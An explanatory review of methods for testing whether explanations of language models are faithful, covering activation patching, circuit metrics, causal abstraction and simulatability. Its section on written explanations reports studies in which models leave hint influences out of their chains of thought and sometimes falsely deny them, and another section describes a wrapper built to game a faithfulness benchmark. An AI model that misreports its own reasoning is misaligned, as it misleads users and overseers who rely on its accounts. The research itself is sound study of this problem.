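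Researchers who keep only the components that affect the output will therefore miss part of the explanation. An earlier study examined how Pythia-70M, a small language model, continues a numbered list. The resulting circuit included a feature for "the next item in a sequence", but nothing that caused that feature to activate. Mueller found the missing steps by explaining the feature's activation instead of the model's output. Features for particular numbers fed into features for lists of numbers, which fed into features for increasing sequences. Including every such local cause would make a circuit unreadable, so he suggests favouring the ones that most shorten the description of the behaviour.

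### The dormant-pathway dispute

Interventions can also make something look like a cause when it normally has no effect. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) studied activation patching, in which a researcher saves activations from one input and inserts them while the model processes another. The patch can cover a whole component or only a direction (a weighted combination of units).

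They illustrate the problem with a network that copies a number *x*. It has three hidden units with the values (*x*, 0, *x*), and its output is 0 times the first, plus 2 times the second, plus 1 times the third. The first unit holds *x* but has no influence on the output. The second could influence the output but is always zero, so the output comes entirely from the third.

With an input of 1 the hidden values are (1, 0, 1), and with an input of 5 they are (5, 0, 5). Patching the third unit from the second run into the first gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5. Suppose the researcher instead patches the average of the first two units and leaves their difference at 1. The average rises from 0.5 to 2.5, so the hidden values become (3, 2, 1) and the output is again 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This patch works by activating the second unit, which no input activates, so the result misleadingly suggests that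 the first two units carry the number to the output.

Makelov and colleagues then found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model. In a typical test sentence, Mary and John go to a shop, John gives milk to someone, and the model has to complete the sentence with that person's name. The right answer is Mary, the name that has occurred only once. Earlier work had traced how the model passes along the position of the repeated name and found that the MLP in layer 8, a block of the network along that path, contributes very little.

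They nevertheless found a direction in that block that seemed to encode the position. Patching it reduced the model's preference for the right name, measured in log-odds, by 47% on average, whereas patching the whole block slightly increased the preference. When they removed the part of the direction that doesn't affect the output of the next weights, the reduction shrank to 13.5%. The same check on a direction in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output, hardly changed the effect (141% before, 128% after).

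Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, deny that this is an illusion. They point out that activations naturally vary in ways that later weights ignore, so a genuine representation may well include an ignored part. They also apply the check to the third unit of the copying network, which everyone agrees carries the input to the output. Without the ignored part, patching from 5 into 1 raises the output only to 1.8, a fifth of the full effect.

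The figure of 1.8 depends on scaling. Removing the ignored part shortens the direction, and Wu and colleagues leave it short. Makelov and colleagues' definition of a patch requires a direction of length 1. Restoring that length gives hidden values of (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of 5, so the third unit passes the check. But the misleading direction then passes too, because what is left of it points the same way. Without rescaling, both lose most of their effect. The check therefore can't distinguish them in this network with or without rescaling. Makelov and colleagues also say that the labels in their small example are artificial, because rotating the hidden layer would swap the roles.

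The dispute is therefore about real models. Wu and colleagues note that patching the GPT-2 direction changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. The model's preference for the right name can halve without changing its answer, for instance if that name's probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that circuits often spread a signal over several components, so a component that accounts for half the preference matters.

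Their best evidence is that they could find such directions even after replacing the block's weights with random numbers. If the search succeeds on random weights, its success on the trained block is no evidence that the block learned to carry the position of a name. This is true whether or not "illusion" is the right word. In practice, both groups would decline to conclude that the block has this role, though for different reasons.

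The problem can also occur without a low success rate. In a second experiment, on facts such as the city where the Eiffel Tower stands, the patches often changed the answer. Wu and colleagues object that each direction was fitted to a single pair of facts and should have been tested on others. Such testing is a good precaution for anyone using the method.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that three common kinds of intervention all push activations away from the values that ordinary inputs produce. They argue that this may not matter if a researcher claims only to be able to control the output with such interventions, but it can matter a great deal if the claim is about how the model normally works.

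In one small example, a network outputs "A" if any of three hidden units is active. Ordinary inputs of class A activate the first or second unit, and inputs of class B activate none. A standard intervention takes the activations for a class B input and adds the average difference between the two classes' activations. In one of two worked cases, the network then outputs "A" only because the third unit is active, which never happens with ordinary inputs.

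Grant and colleagues reduced the drift in a 7-billion-parameter language model by penalising patched activations that were far from natural ones, and the interventions remained as accurate as before. They warn that hidden pathways may remain even when there is less drift, and they have no general way to tell harmful drift from harmless drift.

Researchers can't always limit themselves to natural cases, because sometimes no natural case separates two candidate causes. In the spam filter's data, for example, no message contains "prize" without an exclamation mark. But the filter could receive such a message, and it would compute all the resulting activations itself. A patch, by contrast, can create activations that no input would produce. In this respect, editing the prompt, as Karvonen and colleagues did with Gemma, is safer than editing the activations, though it reveals less about what happens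 inside the model.

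## What it means for an explanation to be faithful

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines the plausibility of an explanation as how convincing it is to people, and its faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. A correct argument for an answer can convince people, but it is not a faithful explanation if the model got the answer some other way, such as from parameter names. A text generator trained on human-written explanations will produce plausible ones, but nothing in its training ties them to what the target model does. Jacovi and Goldberg worry about cases such as a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and assumes that the explanation shows how the model reached the prediction.

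Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that researchers shouldn't ask people to judge whether an explanation is faithful, since anyone who could judge this would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. They also argue against measuring faithfulness by how well people perform a task with the help of explanations. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model's output is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. People would trust the sensible-looking highlights more and make better decisions, but the highlights would show nothing about how the model works.

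The argument about people's opinions doesn't apply when researchers build a small model to carry out a procedure they already know. They can then check whether an explanation method recovers that procedure. For any other model, they need an indirect test, which depends on the form of the explanation.

### Matching outputs and matching steps

Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation *behaviourally* faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and *explanatorily* faithful if its steps also match what happens inside the model.

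Two ways of sorting a list show the difference. Bubble sort goes through the list from left to right, swapping any two neighbours that are in the wrong order, and repeats this until no swaps are needed. Selection sort finds the smallest number and swaps it into first place, then finds the smallest of the rest and swaps it into second place, and so on.

| | Bubble sort | Selection sort |
|---|---|---|
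| Start | 3, 4, 2, 1 | 3, 4, 2, 1 |
| After one round | 3, 2, 1, 4 | 1, 4, 2, 3 |
| After two rounds | 2, 1, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 4, 3 |
| After three rounds | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |

Selection sort and bubble sort return the same result for every list, so "it runs selection sort" is a behaviourally faithful explanation of a program that runs bubble sort. But the explanation is wrong about the steps in between. Someone who believed it and stopped the program after one round would expect the smallest number to have been moved to first place, but the program would have moved the largest number to last place.

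Many tests of faithfulness don't account for the possibility that two models make the same predictions by reasoning differently. Jacovi and Goldberg found that some rest on the assumption, which they do not defend, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Under that assumption, a method that correctly reported bubble sort for one program and selection sort for another would be unfaithful, because it gave different explanations of identical behaviour.

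Ayonrinde and Jaburi define explanatory faithfulness as how close the activations *s*ᵢ that an explanation predicts at each layer *i* are to the model's real activations *x*ᵢ, for a given set of inputs. The definition doesn't specify how to measure closeness. A more serious difficulty is that an explanation such as "bubble sort" predicts half-sorted lists, not activations, so someone has to decide which activations represent which list. With enough freedom in that decision, they could make almost any explanation fit.

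### Highlighted words

The simplest explanations of a language model's output highlight the words in the input that mattered. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets, test the highlights by deleting words. Let *m*(*x*) be the probability that the model gives its chosen answer for the full input *x*, let *r* be the highlighted words alone, and let *x*∖*r* be the input without them. Then

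comprehensiveness = *m*(*x*) − *m*(*x*∖*r*)

sufficiency = *m*(*x*) − *m*(*r*)

Suppose a model is 70% confident that the review "I like this movie. The acting is great" is positive, and an explanation highlights "like" and "great". If confidence falls to 40% without those two words, comprehensiveness is 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3. If it is 65% with only those two words, sufficiency is 0.7 − 0.65 = 0.05. High comprehensiveness is good because it means the model needed the words, and low sufficiency is good because it means the model needed little else. (Some later papers reverse the sign of sufficiency.)

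These measures separate faithfulness from plausibility to some extent. On movie reviews, DeYoung and colleagues compared highlights from a network's attention weights, which control how it combines information from different words, with highlights from LIME, a method that repeatedly alters the input and records the output. The attention highlights agreed better with the words people had marked as evidence (0.417 against 0.280), but the LIME highlights scored higher on comprehensiveness (0.187 against 0.129).

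Deleting words can leave text like "I this movie. The acting is", and the model may lose confidence because the text is garbled, whichever words are missing. Combining the two measures makes this problem worse. Subtracting sufficiency from comprehensiveness gives *m*(*r*) − *m*(*x*∖*r*), so the model's confidence in the actual review cancels out and the score depends entirely on two fragments that nobody wrote.

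*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) shows that a model can be altered to score higher on comprehensiveness, a measure of faithfulness, without changing its predictions or explanations for real inputs. The model is placed inside a wrapper, which detects whether the input is a full text, a set of highlighted words or the remainder. The wrapper passes full texts to the original model. It reports complete confidence in the original answer for highlighted words and none for the remainder. On movie reviews with attention highlights, this raised comprehensiveness from 0.18 to 0.89, although the predictions and highlights for real reviews stayed the same. Even random highlights scored 0.65 with the wrapper, compared with 0.38 for LIME without it.

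The wrapped model is a different model, and the scores correctly describe what it does with fragments, but the purpose was to explain what it does with reviews. Most developers wouldn't build such a wrapper, though a company that wanted to top a leaderboard might. The experiment also shows that an ordinary model's odd behaviour on fragments could raise or lower its score for reasons unrelated to its explanations.

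Retraining the model on texts with missing words would make the fragments more familiar to it, but the test would then evaluate the retrained model instead of the original. Another method, EVAL-X, leaves the original model unchanged and uses a second model, trained on randomly masked texts, to predict the answer from the highlights. Its designers wanted to catch highlights that merely encode the answer, as when a program highlights a full stop for every positive review and a comma for every negative one. Hsia and colleagues found two such encoding schemes that got the best possible scores on EVAL-X.

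### Circuits

For a circuit, the usual test is whether that part of the network can do the job alone. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, give the formula

circuit error = 1 − (1/*n*) Σ 𝟙[*S*(*x*) = *g*(*x*)]

where *S*(*x*) is the circuit's output on input *x*, *g*(*x*) is the whole model's output, 𝟙 is 1 if they agree and 0 otherwise, and the sum runs over *n* inputs. If they agree on 95 inputs out of 100, the error is 0.05. This is a measure of behavioural faithfulness, since it compares only outputs, and several different circuits in one network can have an error of zero.

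A circuit can't run without the rest of the network, so researchers have to replace the activations outside it, which is called ablation. They may use zeros, the activations' averages over many inputs, or their values on another input. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that this choice can change whether a circuit appears faithful. They retested a well-known GPT-2 circuit for completing a sentence about John and Mary with the right name. The original researchers had measured how far the model's score for the right name exceeded its score for the wrong one, and reported that the circuit preserved 87% of this margin. Miller and colleagues instead ablated connections between components rather than whole components, because this fits the original hypothesis better, and the typical figure was well over 100%. Other reasonable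 choices gave figures below 0%.

A circuit's faithfulness score also depends on whether we average before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the full model's margins on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 2 and 2. The circuit's average margin is 2 and the model's is 2.5, so the circuit preserves 80%. But if we calculate a percentage for each prompt first, we get 50% and 200%, which average 125%. Miller and colleagues also found that the percentages varied widely between prompts, with a few in the tens of thousands, so a good average doesn't show that the circuit works like the model on any particular prompt.

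Part of the disagreement arises because researchers are asking different questions. Miller and colleagues studied a tiny network compiled from a known program, so the correct circuit was not in doubt. The program calculates what share of the characters so far are the letter x, which requires knowing each character's position. Setting one particular connection to zero removes the positions, and the network fails. Replacing that connection's value with its value from another input changes nothing, because the positions are the same in every input. Whether the connection belongs to the circuit therefore depends on whether tracking position is part of what researchers want to explain. Three automatic circuit-finding methods had seemed to fall short on this network, but all three recovered the "correct" circuit perfectly once it was defined using the same kind of ablation as the methods.

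Setting activations to zero helps explain why GPT-2 continues the sentence with a name at all, while replacing them with their averages over similar sentences helps explain why it chooses Mary and not John. This resembles van Fraassen's point that an explanation tells us why one thing happened rather than some particular alternative.

Explanations can still disagree after the contrast is stated. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) ran circuit searches on the same task with 15,840 combinations of settings, all taken from published software. About half produced a circuit, and a fixed rule turned each circuit into a short statement about its size and which layers it mostly used. Two randomly chosen combinations led to different statements 73.2% of the time. Fixing the ablation method reduced this only to 70.1%, and fixing the metric reduced it to 59.4%. The most common statement placed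 the behaviour in the early layers, and the next most common placed it in the late layers. Mahale studied only one small model and one task, and the circuits did agree more than random ones of the same size, so the agreement wasn't all chance. But a single circuit with a good score is weak evidence about where in the network a behaviour comes from.

### Proposed algorithms

Researchers who have a complete algorithm in mind can test whether a network follows its steps as well as whether it produces the same outputs. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) gives an example in which the input is two pairs of shapes and the output is True if both pairs match or neither does. The obvious algorithm checks whether each pair matches, then whether the two results are the same. A network could give all the right outputs without doing this, for example by memorising the answer for each of the 81 possible inputs.

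An *interchange intervention* tests whether some group of neurons holds the result of the first check. It needs two inputs, a base and a source:

| | First pair matches? | Second pair matches? | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base: triangle, triangle, triangle, square | Yes | No | False |
| Source: square, triangle, triangle, triangle | No | Yes | False |
| Base, with the first result taken from the source | No | No | True |

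1. Work out what the algorithm would give if its first result came from the source and everything else from the base. Here it would give True.
2. Run the network on the source and save the activations of the neurons under test.
3. Run the network on the base, but overwrite those neurons with the saved activations.
4. Check whether the network's output is also True.

The example is a good one because the network should answer False to either input alone, so it can't get True by simply repeating one of its usual answers. *Interchange-intervention accuracy* is the share of such swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output:

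accuracy = (number of swaps with matching outputs) / (number of swaps tried)

If the base and source are always the same input, nothing changes in the swap and the measure reduces to ordinary agreement on outputs.

Even perfect accuracy leaves some doubt about what the neurons represent. Suppose they store the two shapes, and a later layer compares the shapes. Swapping the neurons' values would bring over the source's first pair, the later layer would detect a mismatch, and the output would be True as predicted. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), which introduced an efficient way to search for such neurons, reports a similar case. In a network that judged whether one word implies another, the search found activations that perfectly matched the yes-or-no relation, but these activations could be split into parts that identified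 the individual words.

Networks also often spread a piece of information over many neurons, so researchers usually apply a mathematical function, called an alignment map, to the activations before making the swap, and undo it afterwards. Most use a rotation, which only changes the directions along which they examine the activations. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network matches any algorithm if the map can be any reversible function. Roughly, as long as different inputs leave different activations, a complicated enough map can itself perform the computation that the explanation attributes to the network, by recovering the input, calculating the algorithm's answer and writing in activations that produce it.

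They confirmed this on language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. With a flexible map, these models reached 100% accuracy on the task with John and Mary. Restricting the map to rotations avoids the problem, but some information in networks seems to have a more complicated form, and Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how complicated a map should be. They also found that simpler maps were enough for a perfect score as training went on, which suggests comparing trained models with random ones. High accuracy is stronger evidence for an explanation if the same search fails on random weights. Makelov and colleagues also used this check on their suspicious directions.

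Grant and colleagues found that the swaps can also put the network in a state that no input would produce. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) provides cases where researchers know whether an intervention got its result in this unnatural way, and uses them to score methods for detecting it.

### Written explanations and planted hints

Researchers can test a written explanation, such as a chain of thought, by changing the prompt and checking whether the explanation mentions the change. In the hint setting, they ask a multiple-choice question once unchanged and once with a cue that points to a particular answer, such as "I think the answer is A". They keep the cases in which the model switches to the suggested answer and count how many of the explanations mention the cue's influence.

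The method goes back to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023). One test question was whether it is plausible that the footballer Wayne Rooney "shot from outside the eighteen". Without a cue, the model reasoned that the phrase was part of football and answered that the sentence was plausible. When the answer to every worked example in the prompt was A, it reasoned that the phrase probably belonged to another sport and chose A, implausible. Of 426 explanations that supported an answer suggested by a cue, only one mentioned the cue.

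Models that write long chains of thought mention more of the cues that influence their answers, but still omit most of them. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) tested six kinds of hint. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its chain of thought mentioned doing so in 25% of cases on average, compared with 39% for DeepSeek R1. Both models date from early 2025, and nobody had trained them specifically to report hints.

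An explanation that leaves out one of several influences is incomplete, but what it does include may be accurate, whereas a denial such as "your suggestion played no part in my answer" is false if the suggestion changed the answer. *Reasoning Models Will Blatantly Lie About Their Reasoning* (Walden, 2026) found that models sometimes make such false denials, even when the prompt allows them to use hints and asks them about unusual content. "Lie" may be too strong a word, because a model might be guessing, with no information about what influenced it. Either way, a user who asks about a cue and gets a false denial is worse off than one who gets no mention of it.

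Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that the hint setting treats incomplete explanations as unfaithful ones. In some models, more than half of the chains of thought judged unfaithful for omitting a hint passed other tests of faithfulness. The percentage of explanations that omit a hint therefore shouldn't be read as the percentage that are false. The explanation about Wayne Rooney is still unfaithful, because it offers a reason that the model would not have given without the cue.

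The hint setting also covers only the influences that researchers think to plant. A model might report every suggestion from a user and never mention that it relies on parameter names. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that nobody can observe a model's decision-making directly, that the available tests rest on different assumptions, and that their conclusions can vary between tasks and models. So if an explanation does well on one test, it's safer to report that result than to call the explanation faithful.

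### Whether faithfulness is a matter of degree

Jacovi and Goldberg think researchers should stop treating faithfulness as pass-or-fail. An explanation approximates what the model does and loses information, so it won't match the model's behavior on some inputs, and anyone who looks hard enough can refute any method. They would rather ask how faithful a method is for a particular model and task, or for which inputs its explanations can be trusted.

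Strict faithfulness is possible, so calling it a "unicorn" goes too far. *Causal Abstraction* includes a small hand-built network for the task with four shapes, and every possible swap matches the algorithm exactly. An explanation can also omit details without getting anything wrong. For example, "It runs bubble sort" can be exactly right about a program while leaving out almost everything about the computer. But for large networks that nobody designed by hand, researchers will usually have to accept some error.

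*Causal Abstraction* defines an approximate version of its criterion, which averages the error over interventions. Suppose a program adds whole numbers, and someone explains it as adding only the tens. For 12 + 25, the explanation gives 10 + 20 = 30, which matches the program's answer of 37 rounded down to the nearest ten. For 17 + 25, it also gives 30, but the program's answer is 42, which rounds down to 40, so the explanation is off by 10. The last digits carry over in 45 of their 100 combinations, so the average error is 4.5. But the error in any single case is 0 if the last digits add up to less than 10, and 10 otherwise. A user who knows this can tell when to rely on the explanation.

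People who have to act on an explanation still need a cut-off, and the right one depends on what they want to do. Mahale proposes one for the technical documents that European law requires for high-risk AI systems. Under its most lenient version, a statement based on a circuit would be acceptable only if at least 80% of reasonable analyses led to it. In the GPT-2 experiment, 41% of analyses led to the most common statement.

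## Whether an explanation must predict new cases

Many researchers who test explanations of language models now use a version of Hempel and Oppenheim's idea that an adequate explanation could have been used to predict the event. They give an explanation to an observer, who may be a person or another model, and check whether it helps the observer predict what the target model will do on other inputs. The test uses only the target model's answers, so researchers don't have to know what happened inside it.

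When an explanation passes, people tend to say that it generalises, but they use the word for three different things:

| What carries over | Example |
|---|---|
| An explanation of one case holds for related inputs | Gemma got `randomNum` wrong because of the names `max` and `min`, so the error should mostly disappear when someone renames them |
| A claim tested on one kind of input holds on another kind | Gemma relies on parameter names in scripts from real users, and also in exam questions |
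| An explanation leads other readers to the same conclusion | Several models read the same reasoning about `randomNum` and all answer 2 to 9 |

The example in the bottom row is deliberately wrong. Readers can agree on a mistake, but their agreement concerns the function rather than Gemma itself.

### Counterfactual simulatability

Suppose a model answers yes to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly. A reader would then expect it to answer yes to "Can penguins fly?" If it does, the explanation is informative about the model even though it is false about birds. This example comes from *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023), the first paper to measure counterfactual simulatability for explanations in ordinary prose. Counterfactual simulatability is the degree to which an explanation helps an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs.

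A sensible explanation can also mislead people about the model. GPT-4 answered that a BLT, a sandwich with bacon, is hard to get in Casablanca, and explained that Morocco is mostly Muslim and people there don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect the same answer about pork belly, but GPT-4 answered that pork belly is not hard to find.

To score an explanation, Chen and colleagues had language models write up to ten follow-up questions. Human annotators judged whether the explanation implied an answer to each one, and if so which. Questions with no implied answer were left out, and two measures summarise the rest:

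precision = (questions where the model gives the implied answer) / (questions with an implied answer)

generality = 1 − (average similarity between two questions with an implied answer)

If an explanation implies answers to six questions and the model gives five of those answers, the explanation's precision is 83%. "Humans do not consume meat" is more general than "Muslims do not consume pork" because it implies answers to a wider variety of questions.

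On yes-or-no questions that require combining several facts, GPT-4's explanations had a precision of 81% when it wrote them before the answer and 84% when it wrote them afterwards. Random guessing would give 50%. To check that the measure could detect bad explanations, Chen and colleagues made models justify the answer they had not chosen, and precision fell from 83% to 38%. People's ratings of how plausible the explanations were had almost no correlation with precision (0.012), although there was fair agreement among the raters (0.388). Training a model to write explanations that people find plausible may therefore not improve their predictive value.

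Precision does not measure how well the observer would have predicted the model's answers without the explanation. Someone who knows only that the model answered yes about eagles might already guess its answer about sparrows.

### Normalized Simulatability Gain

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, fill this gap by having the observer predict twice. The observer sees the original question, the model's answer and a related question, and predicts the model's answer to the related question. It then predicts again with the explanation added. If *A*₀ is the observer's accuracy without explanations and *A*₁ its accuracy with them, then

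Normalized Simulatability Gain (NSG) = (*A*₁ − *A*₀) / (1 − *A*₀)

Suppose accuracy rises from 0.75 to 0.82. The gain is 0.07 out of a possible 0.25, so NSG is 0.07/0.25 = 0.28, which means the explanations reduced the number of wrong predictions by 28%. A rise from 0.50 to 0.57 is also a gain of 0.07, but NSG is only 0.14 because the possible gain was twice as large. NSG is 1 if the explanations make prediction perfect, 0 if they make no difference and negative if they make it worse.

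The result depends heavily on which related questions the researchers choose. If they change one feature at a time, they miss how features combine. If they insert random words or let a model edit freely, they may get text nobody would write or a description of a patient who couldn't exist. A question too different from the original tests the observer's knowledge of something else. For example, a model might explain that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea by comparing their weights, but that explanation doesn't help an observer predict the model's answer about a dollar bill unless the observer knows what weight the model would assign to the bill.

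Mayne and colleagues took their related questions from seven existing datasets. In six of them, each entry lists features of a patient, employee or other person, which a template turns into a short description. The model must make a yes-or-no prediction, such as whether the patient has heart disease. The counterfactual is another entry from the same dataset that differs in at most two features (a Hamming distance of at most two), for instance age and type of chest pain. The seventh dataset, Moral Machines, contains dilemmas about whom a vehicle should hit, which they paired by a separate procedure. They used 1,000 pairs from each dataset, or 7,000 in all.

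The experiment covered 18 models, most of them current at the end of 2025, and averaged the results over five observer models. Every model's explanations helped, with NSG ranging from 11.0% for the smallest Qwen 3 model to 36.5% for Gemma 3 4B. Gemini 3 Flash was close to the worked example, with accuracy rising from 74.6% to 82.4% and an NSG of 30.8%. Explanations improved with model size among the smaller open models, but there was no clear trend among the commercial ones.

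No explanation could have raised these scores to 100%, because a model that answers the same question differently each time is partly unpredictable. Mayne and colleagues estimated the highest possible NSG for two models by sampling their answers repeatedly and scoring a hypothetical observer who always predicted the most likely answer. The maximum was 77.8% for Qwen3-32B, whose explanations achieved 35.6%, and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B, whose explanations achieved 34.9%. Randomness in the answers therefore accounts for less than half of each model's shortfall from 100%.

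Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five observers predicted wrongly after reading it. Between 5% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, depending on the model. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 could continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It continued straight and explained that, since the numbers were equal, it would follow the principle of "not taking active measures". When the men and women changed places, it swerved. The men died both times, which is consistent with sparing the women but not with the stated principle. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same on this question. The percentages may be a little too high as a measure of misleading explanations, since they include cases where the observers would have been wrong anyway.

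NSG also varied widely across the seven datasets in the average. It was 42.8% on a diabetes dataset and 6.0% on the moral dilemmas. Gemma 3 12B scored −30.4% on those dilemmas, which means an observer would have predicted its choices better by ignoring its explanations.

### Human observers

All the observers in that study were models. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) reports a similar test with 28 people. Participants saw a yes-or-no question, GPT-4's answer, which was presented as a robot's, and a follow-up question. They predicted the robot's answer to the follow-up, with and without its explanation, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

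When people were given explanations, the accuracy of their predictions rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, about 14 more correct predictions in 700, which could easily be chance. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38. If explanations are meant to help people decide when to rely on a model, it is worrying that these made people much more confident but not noticeably more accurate.

Model judges seemed to benefit far more. Accuracy rose by about 30 percentage points for a weaker judge and 15 for a stronger one. However, Hong and Roth also report how often the judges made a guess, so part of this gain may come from guessing more often. On the questions that people had answered, the model judge made the same prediction as the person only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for two coin tosses. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each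 other, but their annotators judged what an explanation implied, which is easier to agree on. A gain for a model judge is therefore poor evidence that an explanation would help a person.

The participants' written reasons show how an explanation can make predictions worse. One explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant concluded that the robot would also call police work dangerous. This was one of several cases where a participant changed a correct prediction to a wrong one because of a plausible detail that had no bearing on the model's answer. Explanations helped most when they stated a criterion that applied directly to the follow-up question.

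### Claims that meet a different distribution

A claim can pass these tests on one kind of input and fail on another. Mayne and colleagues found that NSG fell steadily as they let the related question differ in up to one, three and then five features. They also tested two models on questions written to detect social stereotypes, such as whether a professor or a truck driver is the incompetent one when the text gives only a weak hint. NSG was 9.4% for Qwen3-32B and 2.9% for Gemma 3 27B, compared with about 35% for both on the main datasets. The explanations therefore helped much less in predicting the models' answers about stereotypes than about medical records and salaries. Nobody knows yet how well explanations predict behaviour when a model has a reason to hide what influenced it.

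An explanation can fail on a new distribution and still be correct for the old cases, just as Hooke's law still holds for springs that aren't overstretched. If parameter names turned out not to affect Gemma's output in some other programming language, they would still explain its error about `randomNum`. The failure would refute only the broader claim that Gemma relies on parameter names whenever it processes code. So it makes sense to treat the range of inputs as part of the claim. Chen and colleagues recommend that the people who develop or use a model decide which inputs matter to them.

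### Leading other models to the same answer

In *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) studied whether one model's reasoning leads other models to the same conclusion. They took one model's chain of thought about a problem, put it where a second model would normally write its own, and let the second model answer. They used five open models, ranging from 1.5 billion to 32 billion weights. A chain of thought often includes the answer, which the second model could copy, so they first had another model delete any explicit statement of it.

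Sharing reasoning between models raised their agreement from 25% to 66% on 100 problems from MedCalc-Bench, which involve working out a clinical value from a patient's notes. On a set of more general tasks, where the models had to describe the rule connecting five inputs with their outputs, agreement rose from 54% to 62%. The most effective reasoning came from several models together. At each step they generated possible next sentences, and a separate model chose the one it rated most probable.

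Some of this agreement was on wrong answers. GPT-OSS-20B got 43% of the medical problems right with its own reasoning but only 24% with the smallest model's reasoning. OpenThinker-7B, by contrast, improved from 24% to 44% when given GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning. Reinforcement learning on the medical problems raised the agreement produced by a small DeepSeek model's reasoning from 0.11 to 0.39, but the accuracy of the models given that reasoning stayed at about 0.30.

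Pal and colleagues also asked 15 computer science and healthcare researchers to rate reasoning from four sources for clarity, ease of following and similar qualities. Reasoning that produced more agreement among models tended to get higher ratings, but four sources are very few for a correlation. The participants also rated the reasoning without using it to solve anything, because many lacked the medical knowledge. Their ratings therefore measure plausibility, and Chen and colleagues did not find plausible explanations to be more predictive.

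Even a perfect result would mostly be evidence about the medical problem. If a chain of thought leads five models to the same dose or risk score, it is an effective argument for that value, but the model that wrote it may have reached the value some other way. The agreement is also not very surprising if deleting the answer from a calculation leaves everything except the final addition. This kind of generalisation is still useful to someone who hopes to learn medicine or mathematics from a model, but it doesn't test whether an explanation is true of the model.

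### Good predictions from false accounts

The two sorting programs showed that a false account can predict every output. The same may be true of accounts of language models. Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. Averaged by family, NSG was between 28.0% and 33.2% with the borrowed explanations, compared with 30.2% to 35.9% with the model's own. Most of the predictive value therefore remained when the explanation came from a model that had no part in producing the behaviour. Whether the remaining difference shows privileged access is disputed.

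This does not prove that the borrowed explanations were false, because models may well use similar criteria. But sometimes their criteria differ. For example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would leave. GPT-5.2 emphasised the employee's short time at the company, whereas Claude cited low salary, junior position, age and education. When the description was changed to give the employee more education and a longer time at the company, the two models gave different answers. All five observers predicted a model's new answer correctly when they had its own explanation and incorrectly when they had the other model's. Cases like this distinguish a true account from a merely plausible one, but they have little effect on an average over thousands of pairs.

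Explanations can also help an observer predict a model by telling the observer about the task. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) tested questions about short passages of text. Llama 3's chain of thought raised an observer's accuracy by 24.0 points when the observer was predicting Llama 3, and by an average of 18.2 points when it was predicting other models. One follow-up question asked when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, and the chain of thought pointed out that the passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine, which would help anyone predict any model that reads carefully.

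Explanations can also improve an observer's predictions by correcting the observer's own bias. In Mayne and colleagues' experiment, the observers expected the model to change its answer too often. When the model gave the same answer to both questions, they wrongly predicted a change in 17% to 39% of cases without explanations and 12% to 20% with them. Mayne and colleagues count this as a benefit of explanations, and it does help the observer. But almost any confident defence of the original answer might have a similar effect, whether or not it described how the model decided.

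### Leaked answers

The simplest way for an explanation to help an observer predict a model's answer is to state the answer. If the question is whether eagles can fly and the explanation ends with "so eagles can fly", the observer can just repeat that. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020) counts an explanation as leaking if an observer can predict the answer from it without seeing the question. Leaking isn't necessarily a fault, since a good explanation may make the answer obvious, but it inflates a score based on how well observers predict the answer.

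The proposed correction is to calculate the gain in accuracy separately for explanations that leak and those that don't, then average the two gains. Suppose 80 explanations out of 100 leak and raise accuracy by 0.30, while the other 20 raise it by 0.02. The ordinary average is 0.244, most of it from the explanations that leak. The adjusted average is (0.30 + 0.02)/2 = 0.16, and the separate figures show that explanations that don't leak barely help.

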